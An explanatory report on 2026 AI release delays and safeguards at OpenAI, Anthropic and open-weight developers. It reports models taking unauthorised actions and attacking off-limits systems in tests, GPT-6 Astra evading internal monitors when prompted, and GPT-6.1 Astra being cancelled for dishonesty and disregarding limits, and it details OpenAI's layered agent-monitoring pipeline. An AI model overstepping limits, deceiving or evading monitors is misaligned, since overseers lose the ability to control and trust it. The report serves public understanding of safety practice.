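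Holding back Astra for its faults was easier because OpenAI had Sol ready and would still have a new model to sell the next day. 杨 reports that Sol took fewer unauthorised actions than its predecessor in difficult tests and never tried to get round OpenAI's automated safety reviewer. Even so, OpenAI gave up its best model shortly before launch, which is a larger sacrifice than delaying the release of a model's weights by two weeks when the paid version is already on sale.

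### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI had also held back the previous Astra model, because of its capabilities rather than its behavior. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

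Further tests confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

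OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. It had not given an earlier launch date, so the length of the safety delay is unknown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while the company built the safeguards below.

| Safeguard | What it does | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Refused 91.5% of requests in hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Present, but others can train it away |
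| Training to respect limits | No attempts to attack off-limits systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time | Present, but others can train it away |
| Tighter refusals for higher-risk accounts | Refuses a wider range of hacking help | None, because there are no accounts |
| Monitoring of agents | Pauses or stops activity that looks unauthorised | Only if the host adds it |
| Restricted access | Offers the most advanced hacking help to chosen testers first | Impossible |
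| Round-the-clock response | Investigates new jailbreaks | Can't repair existing copies |

GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 41 percent of the requests it should have refused, and Astra with 8.5 percent, about a fifth as many. These are OpenAI's own tests, though, and real attackers will try things the company didn't think of. The 56 percent figure comes from a version of Sol without its usual safeguards, so it doesn't describe the model customers got.

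Most of the rows depend on OpenAI running the model, which helps explain how the company could sell a model with its highest danger rating within a month of the first warning.

The restrictions also annoyed customers. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of vetted companies, and within hours Sam Altman apologised to paying subscribers for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar. The company had warned that the new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Annoyed subscribers can cancel, so safety restrictions can also cost developers revenue, mainly on paid models.

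### Limited release at Anthropic

Anthropic had gone further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model's hacking skill too dangerous for a public launch, so it gave access to about a dozen founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and then to about 40 other organisations. By June the group had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

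That month Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. The approach resembles Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, but a developer that plans to publish weights eventually gives everyone the full model. Anthropic could keep Mythos restricted for as long as it liked and sell the public the safer version.

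Anthropic gave up the wider sales that Mythos Preview might have brought, at least for a time. But the partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, and early access may have strengthened Anthropic's relationships with these attractive customers. It is hard to say how much the company lost on balance.

### Delays that the US government asked for

A delay is good evidence of a developer's own priorities only if the developer chose it, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The government asked for the delay in June 2026 because of national security concerns, including possible misuse by foreign militaries. Until the public launch, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release*. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*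 dates the public launch to July 9, so the delay, which began in June, lasted between 9 and 38 days.

OpenAI still lost time on the market because of the delay, and it did more testing before the government approved a wide launch. But the delay is better evidence of the government's caution than of OpenAI's.

Anthropic had even less choice when a government export control order on June 12 led it to abruptly disable its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable returned to general use, while Mythos remained available only to some trusted American organisations.

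Nobody could have carried out a similar order for GLM-5.3 once its weights were public, but a hosted model is exposed to official demands for as long as the developer sells it. Developers of paid models may do more safety work for this reason, since a government that loses confidence can cut off their revenue overnight.

The voluntary delays weren't entirely free of government pressure. In August the government was still working out how to review models before release. President Trump had already signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. OpenAI may have delayed Astra partly because it expected officials to ask it to. There is no evidence that they did, so it is still reasonable to count the delay as OpenAI's own decision.

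### Safety work that continues after launch

After releasing a paid model, OpenAI filters requests, bans abusers and fixes jailbreaks. It also monitors its own agents for actions that no user asked for.

OpenAI described its internal version of this monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

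This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers, or roughly $20 for every $100 OpenAI spends running them, though the share varies a lot between tasks. The figure covers training and research inside the company, not customers' use. Constantin reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

In September OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors every task in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no amount. If the 20 percent rate applied there too, OpenAI would spend $4.2 million on monitoring for every $21 million it spent running those tasks. By the rough estimate given earlier, the computing for the whole gpt-oss-120b training run also cost $4.2 million. Running such tasks could easily cost $21 million for a product as popular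 as ChatGPT.

Staff costs are harder to estimate because OpenAI has not published the size of its team that responds to new jailbreaks at all hours. Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours.

Some of this work also protects the business. At the end of September, an OpenAI post listed under *Security* said the company had disrupted a coordinated campaign to distil its models, which means training a competing model on their answers. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to models with fewer safeguards, but it also takes customers from the original developer.

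### Shorter testing for models that can be fixed later

Some evidence also suggests that developers sometimes take less care with paid models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for its flagships from months to days. Before GPT-4o's launch in 2024, more than 100 outside testers had worked on successive versions of it for several months, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

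Faster testing isn't always worse, because software can now run many thousands of attacks in a day. OpenAI uses automated attackers to check its newer models. But specialists find some problems only after weeks of working with a model, and the newspaper's report suggests that flagships don't always get the most careful treatment.

Being able to fix a model later may encourage this, because a developer that expects to repair flaws after launch gains less from finding them beforehand, and testing delays revenue. OpenAI launched GPT-5 while it was still patching a known jailbreak. It also released GPT-6 Astra although the model had become harder to monitor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI some evidence that the risk was acceptable, but the company was still investigating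 the monitoring problem at launch.

On the other hand, a developer can use the same flexibility to start cautiously. OpenAI said Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and that it planned to relax them as it learned more. The developer of an open model can't adjust its safeguards like this.

OpenAI has become more cautious since 2025, at least in how it develops models. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It now requires an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, before its own staff can use models like Astra. On the day the GPT-6.1 Astra news broke, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any such training.

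In November, OpenAI described the safeguards it uses from training to public release. They include training without an internet connection and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These changes don't fully address the 2025 complaint, because a company can pause training for two weeks and still give outside testers only a few days. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra addresses it better, because the company acted on concerns that internal testers raised shortly before a planned launch.

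By contrast, Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it had no need to do the same.

### Whether capability or openness explains the delays

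OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its safety requirements first on a model's capability. OpenAI can't deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, so one whose weights OpenAI meant to publish would need the same protection at that stage as one it meant to sell. Openness would make a difference only later, when OpenAI had to show that its safeguards would still work once other people had the model.

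Most of the 2026 delays fit this pattern. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra each brought a large advance in hacking ability, and GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most capable model when the government asked for more time. GLM-5.3 also fits, since Z.ai held back the weights after the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Gemma 3 and Inkling were open but well behind the best models, and neither had a long safety delay.

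But openness explains OpenAI's different treatment of gpt-oss and GPT-5 much better than capability does. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss by about three weeks, although it was no more dangerous than the paid o3 even after worst-case fine-tuning. OpenAI announced no safety delay for GPT-5, which it released two days after gpt-oss and treated as High capability.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, objecting to the model's dishonesty and disregard for limits. Dangerous abilities alone can't explain the decision, because OpenAI was already selling the model's predecessor, which had a Critical rating. Capability still mattered indirectly, because an agent that works longer and more persistently without supervision can do more damage when it oversteps.

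Counting announced delays also understates the effect of openness. OpenAI never delayed an open release of GPT-6 Astra, because it never planned one. Developers usually rule out publishing the weights of their most dangerous models long before they set a launch date, so the fact that an open release can't be undone may have its strongest effect on which models they consider releasing openly.
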